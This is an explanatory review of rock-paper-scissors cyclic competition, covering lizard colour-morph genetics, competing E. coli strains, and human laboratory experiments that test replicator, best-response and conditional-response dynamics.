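*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, January 2026) undermines the assumption that each colour breeds true. Corl, Guzman and colleagues compared the DNA of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that separated them. All the orange males had two copies of one variant, O, while 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of another, B. There was no third variant for yellow, although earlier models had assumed one. Of 20 yellow males, 16 carried B, like most of the blue males.

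Corl and colleagues propose that a male with B becomes blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not. Some yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory becomes free. But the trigger is still a hypothesis and will be hard to test. Corl told The New York Times (2026) that controlled genetic experiments were not possible because males do not develop their colours in captivity.

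Field counts over 14 years support the new model. The shares of blue and yellow males tended to rise and fall together, as they should if both colours come from the same variant. The earlier genetic model predicts negative correlations instead. So does a zero-sum game of the Rock-Paper-Scissors type when the population follows a small closed loop, because each type peaks at a different time, which makes any two shares negatively correlated.

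This weakens the earlier fit of the replicator equation, which treated orange, blue and yellow as three inherited strategies, but the males may still play a game with cyclic payoffs. Corl and colleagues kept those payoffs and simulated both genetic systems. One version of their two-variant model cycled every six generations, while the three-variant model took 44. The cycle in nature takes about five years, and a generation is about a year because most of these lizards live for only one breeding season. Other versions of the two-variant model settled at a steady mixture, so the genetics alone does not guarantee a cycle.

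The two-variant system also preserves diversity better. In populations of 100 simulated for 1,000 generations, the three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of trials. The two-variant model lost one in 3% of trials when 40% of the males with B became yellow, and never when the proportion adjusted to the number of orange males.

It may also explain how a cycle can begin. If Paper appears by mutation in a population of Rock, it eliminates Rock before Scissors can arise. A single variant that produces two behaviours avoids this problem, because one more mutation can complete the cycle.

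A new type can also end a long coexistence. In the same issue of *Science*, Uller and colleagues reported in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* that a new form of the European wall lizard is displacing colour types that had coexisted for millions of years. This resembles adding a fourth strategy that beats the other three, but it is unclear whether the original types played Rock-Paper-Scissors. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* (2020) found that wall lizards of different colours did not differ in how they behaved towards others or used space.

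### Three strains of bacteria

Cycles seem rare in animals but are widespread in microbes, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023). The best-known case involves three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain (C) makes a toxin called colicin, to which it is immune. A second (S) is sensitive to the toxin, and a third (R) is resistant but does not make the toxin. C kills S. S grows faster than R, because resistance interferes with the uptake of nutrients. R grows faster than C, because making the toxin slows C's growth.

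Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002), in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, grew the three strains together on plates and in flasks. On the plates, where cells competed only with their neighbours and left their offspring nearby, all three strains survived. In the flasks, where mixing brought all the cells into contact, R quickly displaced the other two strains, as Toma (2002) reports in *The diversity game*.

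The flask is closer to the random pairing that the replicator equation assumes. To see why mixing matters, suppose that S, R and C grow at rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and that the toxin kills S-cells at a rate of 3c, where c is the share of C. These payoffs define a matrix game, but not Rock-Paper-Scissors. C can displace S only if c is above 1/15, because a few producers make too little toxin to offset their slower growth. R always grows faster than C. Both are immune and gain equally from the death of S-cells, but only C is slowed by making the toxin.

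If the three strains start with equal shares, C nearly eliminates S, and R then replaces C, both under the replicator equation and in a real flask. Under the equation, a tiny share of S would remain and eventually take over from R, because no share ever reaches zero. In a flask, the last S-cells can die, which leaves R as the winner.

On a plate, the toxin stays close to the cells that make it, so even a small patch of C has a high local concentration of toxin, and C-cells gain the space left by the cells they kill. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review, describes how the strain occupying each patch then keeps changing, as C displaces S, R displaces C and S displaces R. Payoffs therefore depend on which strains are neighbours, so the replicator equation for the overall shares cannot explain why all three survive.

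Local competition does not always preserve all three strains. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* (2014), a droplet with equal numbers of a sensitive, a resistant and a toxin-producing strain spread outwards over fresh ground. The sensitive strain died out, although the three competed in a cycle. Earlier work that found coexistence had started with separate single-strain colonies in a regular pattern, whereas here the strains began mixed and the toxin reached over long distances. Movement can also prevent coexistence. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) simulated three cyclic competitors in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* and found that all three coexist when individuals move slowly, but not when they move faster than a critical rate.

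One bacterial experiment fits a prediction of the zero-sum theory. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* (2020) describes three engineered strains, each with a different toxin that kills one of the others. The strain with the weakest toxin came to dominate. At the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each strain's share is proportional to the stake between the other two. If A has the weakest toxin and kills B, there is therefore little of C, the strain that kills A. C is then the most likely to die out by chance, leaving A with only B, which it can beat.

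### People in continuous time

Laboratory experiments with people allow a sharper test, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, used games with the same equilibrium (25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors) and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. Measured from the payoff for a tie, the rewards and costs were:

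| Game | Rewards for winning | Costs of losing | Replicator prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 60, 60, 30 | 12, 12, 6 | spirals inwards |
| **Unstable** | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 | spirals outwards |

They also used a version of the unstable game with the cycle reversed. In each of 11 sessions, eight students played against the average of the group in three-minute periods. Each student chose a pure or mixed strategy by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what each choice would currently earn. In the "slow" treatment, a student's actual mixture moved gradually towards the chosen one, taking ten seconds to go from one corner to another. In other treatments, the mixture changed instantly, or everyone chose simultaneously in 20 rounds.

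The groups cycled in the predicted directions, including the opposite direction in the reversed game. In one typical slow period of the unstable game, a group completed ten cycles. The cycles were consistently larger in the unstable games than in the stable one. These results confirm the main qualitative predictions of evolutionary game theory, although other rules besides the replicator equation make the same predictions.

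The size of the cycles does not fit the replicator equation. Near the equilibrium mixture, the equation predicts that the distance from equilibrium grows about 11-fold with each turn in the unstable game and shrinks by the same factor in the stable one. A group that began close to equilibrium in the unstable game should have approached the edge of the triangle within a turn or two. Instead, the cycles stayed well inside the triangle, and in most groups they shrank from the first period to the last. In the stable game the cycles never died out, and the groups were still about 0.10 from equilibrium in later periods.

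The best-response dynamic comes closer to the observed cycles. In the unstable game it leads to the *Shapley triangle*, a smaller triangular path inside the triangle of states, but the observed cycles were smaller still. Cason and colleagues found a better match in the *perturbed best-response dynamic*, in which people usually choose what pays best but sometimes make mistakes. These mistakes pull the group towards the centre, which makes the cycle smaller than the Shapley triangle.

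Perturbed best response explains the cycles in the stable game only if people also adjust in large steps. In one simulation, a group settled down unless each step covered more than about 30% of the way to its target. Cason and colleagues acknowledge that they developed this part of the theory after collecting the data.

The experiment was also a poor setting for imitation, the usual justification for applying the replicator equation to people. The coloured triangle showed students their best reply, so they had no need to copy anyone. A version of the equation with frequent copying errors might keep the cycles away from the edge. The results count against the basic equation, but not against every rule based on copying.

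Average behaviour was close to the Nash equilibrium in every treatment. In the unstable games, the average position along the Shapley triangle is a rival prediction, with 24% Rock and 31% Paper in the original version. This prediction was closer to average behaviour, by straight-line distance, than the Nash equilibrium was in four of the five treatments. The exception was the original unstable game with slow adjustment, where students averaged 23% Rock, 28% Paper and 49% Scissors.

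### People in separate rounds

Cycles are harder to detect when everyone chooses at the same time. Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when it was played in rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) argues that their method of counting cycles contained two mathematical mistakes, and that correcting these shows significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous choices.

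In an experiment published in 2015, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues looked instead at the distance from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues summarise an earlier version. In each of 30 sessions, eight people played 100 rounds against everyone else in their group. A loss was worth −1 and a win was worth 0.1, 1 or 3, depending on the session. The equal mixture is the only Nash equilibrium in all three games, but it is an ESS only when a win is worth 3.

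Average choices were close to equal in all three games. When a win paid 1 or 3, groups were about as far from the equal mixture as they would have been if everyone had chosen at random. When a win paid only 0.1, they were further away, as the theory predicts for an unstable equilibrium. Classical game theory predicts no difference, since the equilibrium is the same in all three games. But the equilibrium also becomes unstable under the best-response dynamic when the payoff for a win falls below 1, so the result does not favour the replicator equation over the best-response dynamic.

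When a win pays 1, the game is zero-sum and the replicator dynamic predicts closed loops. If eight people each choose at random, their group is typically about 0.29 from the equal mixture, more than a third of the distance to a corner. Random variation of this size would have hidden all but the largest loops in the experiment.

Longer experiments can detect a slow cycle beneath this noise. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 60 groups of six people play 300 rounds in random pairs. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. The groups completed about two or three cycles per hundred rounds, and neither the direction nor the frequency of the cycles depended much on the reward for winning.

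Under the replicator equation, the cycles should die out if the payoff for a win is more than 2 and grow if it is less. In such small groups, chance could sustain them even when the equilibrium is stable, so their persistence alone does not refute the equation. Wang and colleagues explained the cycles with a different model, *conditional response*, in which the probability that a player repeats or changes a choice depends only on whether the player has just won, tied or lost. With probabilities measured from the players' choices, the model reproduced the cycles without further adjustment.

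The model can produce a cycle even if individuals have no tendency to change in a particular direction. Suppose that winners usually repeat their choice, while losers often switch and are equally likely to pick either alternative. If most of the group plays Rock, Paper players usually win and stay with Paper, while Scissors players usually lose and switch. Paper becomes more common than Scissors, so the group starts to move from Rock towards Paper. Players don't need to know the state of the group or compare earnings.

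*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of this research, cautions that the conditional-response model describes behaviour without explaining where its probabilities come from. They might result from a more basic learning process. The experiment therefore shows that a rule with no comparison of payoffs can account for the cycles, but it leaves open whether people came to follow that rule by learning which choices give higher payoffs.
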